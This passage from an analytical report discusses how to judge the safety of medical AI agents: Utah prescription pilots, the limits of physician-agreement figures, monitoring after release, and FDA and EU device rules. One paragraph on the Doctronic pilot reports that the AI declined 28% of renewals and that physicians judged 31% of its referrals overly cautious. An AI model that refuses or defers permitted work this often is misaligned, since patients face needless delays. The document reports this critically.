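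The calculation also makes the system look better than the evidence justifies. It assumes that every patient has the same risk of an error, but errors tend to cluster in particular groups. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, a clean record shows only that the error rate for people like them is probably below about 6%. If the company changes the model after 300 patients, the earlier results come from a system that is no longer in use. And a clean record shows only that nobody noticed an error.

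In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, so an absence of adverse events in those 100 patients shows only that the system is safe when physicians review its prescriptions. To learn whether the system is safe on its own, the state would have to count the serious errors in the prescriptions the system proposes, including those the physicians correct.

The other target, 95% agreement, is also loose. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The five disagreements could be matters of taste, or one could be a treatment that is dangerous in pregnancy, so someone has to read them.

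#### An earlier pilot with repeat prescriptions

Results are already available from another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. Before the pilot began in January 2026, Doctronic told regulators that its AI's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Medical Economics (2026).

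Agreement was lower in the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. This doesn't prove that the AI did worse with real patients, because renewing a prescription is a different task from treating an urgent problem. But the 99% agreement in the earlier test would have been too high a prediction for the pilot.

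When a physician wanted more information before renewing, a second one reviewed the case. The first physician approved 91% of the renewals, and either the first or the second approved 97%. Counting this way can only raise agreement, because nobody seems to have given a second opinion on the renewals that the first physician approved. Some of those might have failed a second review.

The AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions. Physicians thought 31% of its referrals to them for clinical reasons were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but the AI would also approve cases it had previously left to a doctor, and the pilot's 91% figure doesn't cover those cases.

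An agent's agreement with doctors is only a substitute for evidence about patients' health. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation by the state's AI office, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, since it would be unreasonable to expect a system to agree with doctors more often than they agree among themselves. But if the AI and the reviewing doctor both miss a dangerous drug interaction, the case still counts as a success.

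It also matters who collects the evidence. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, although the state has since arranged an outside evaluation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended suspending the pilot. The AI office declined. Hooper Lundy describes an analysis that supported the office's position, in which reported incidents ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

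Utah explicitly gives no assurance that an agent it permits is good, though patients may take a state's permission as evidence of that. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that its arrangement with Nolla Health is not an endorsement, and bars the company from implying one in its advertising. The company may still truthfully advertise that the state authorised the pilot, and few patients will understand the difference between authorisation and endorsement.

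### Monitoring after release

Even a good pilot includes too few patients to reveal rare harms, and it can't show the effects of later changes to the model or to the mix of people who use it. Monitoring can detect both because it continues for as long as the agent is in use. It provides the strongest evidence about an agent's safety if it records what happened to patients, but weak evidence if it records only what the agent wrote.

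Sampling conversations at random is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Suppose an agent prescribes for 1,000 patients a month and makes a serious error with one in 1,000. If physicians review a random 10% of cases, they will take ten months on average to find a serious error, by which time the agent will have made about ten. Reviewing every side effect, as Nolla Health promises to do, should find some of these errors sooner, provided patients report their side effects.

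Reviewers can be more likely to find serious mistakes if they concentrate on the conversations where an undetected mistake would do the most harm. For a chatbot that advises on symptoms, those are the conversations in which it told someone not to seek care. Even when that advice was wrong, the record may show only that the patient thanked the chatbot, so someone has to contact a sample of these patients a few days later or check whether they went to hospital.

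Monitoring also has to detect gradual changes. The Utah office lists four ways a state might oversee medical AI in the long run. One is to monitor a system throughout its life for adverse outcomes, bias and changes in performance. Another resembles the training of a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the system, which would then go through a supervised "digital residency" and remain subject to enforcement by the licensing authority. But a doctor's licence is based on the assumption that the doctor will change little from month to month, whereas a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight. A licence for software would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test.

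Monitoring alone can't show whether patients would have been better off without the agent. If 20 out of 10,000 users have a serious delay in treatment, the same number might have had one if they had searched the internet instead. A health service could find out by introducing the agent in some randomly chosen clinics first and comparing their patients' health with that of patients elsewhere. The Indian team behind MATRI also assigned people at random, but it counted messages, not health outcomes.

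### When regulators require evidence

American and European medical-device laws require some makers of patient-facing software to produce evidence before they sell it. Whether a maker must do so depends mainly on what it intends the product to do, which regulators infer from the product's claims and instructions.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unless the risk is low, the FDA generally has to review it before sale. The most common route is to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which doesn't always require a trial with patients. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), the FDA has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, but many of these help professionals read scans.

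In 2016 Congress exempted software from FDA regulation if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and makes no claim about disease. It also exempted some tools that advise health professionals, if the professional can check the basis of the advice. This second exemption doesn't cover chatbots for patients, presumably because patients are less able to check. However, for years the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against simple, low-risk apps that use a list of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a doctor.

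In the European Union, a chatbot that its maker sells to help with diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and its risk class usually requires an independent body to assess it. The maker has to supply a clinical evaluation, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will add to these requirements.

General chatbots, which their makers don't sell for diagnosis or treatment, mostly fall outside American and European medical device rules. So do appointment-booking assistants and coaches for sleep or exercise that make no medical claims. A statement that a chatbot is "not intended for diagnosis" may therefore matter more to the company than to its users. It helps the company argue that the product isn't a medical device, but a regulator can also consider how the company advertises it.

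AI that prescribes is harder to classify. Doctronic has argued that its system practises medicine, which states regulate, and so falls outside the FDA's authority. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She said Nolla Health's pilot raises the question of whether its system is a device that needed the FDA's permission. Utah's agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal approval it needs.

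The evidence a company must produce by law depends more on what it claims than on how many patients rely on its product. An app that claims to diagnose skin conditions may need a clinical evaluation, while a general chatbot that answers the same questions for millions of people may need none. Before recommending an agent, hospitals and insurers could require more evidence than the law requires, including results from people like their own patients who used the current version and the number of cases behind any claim that it made no serious errors.
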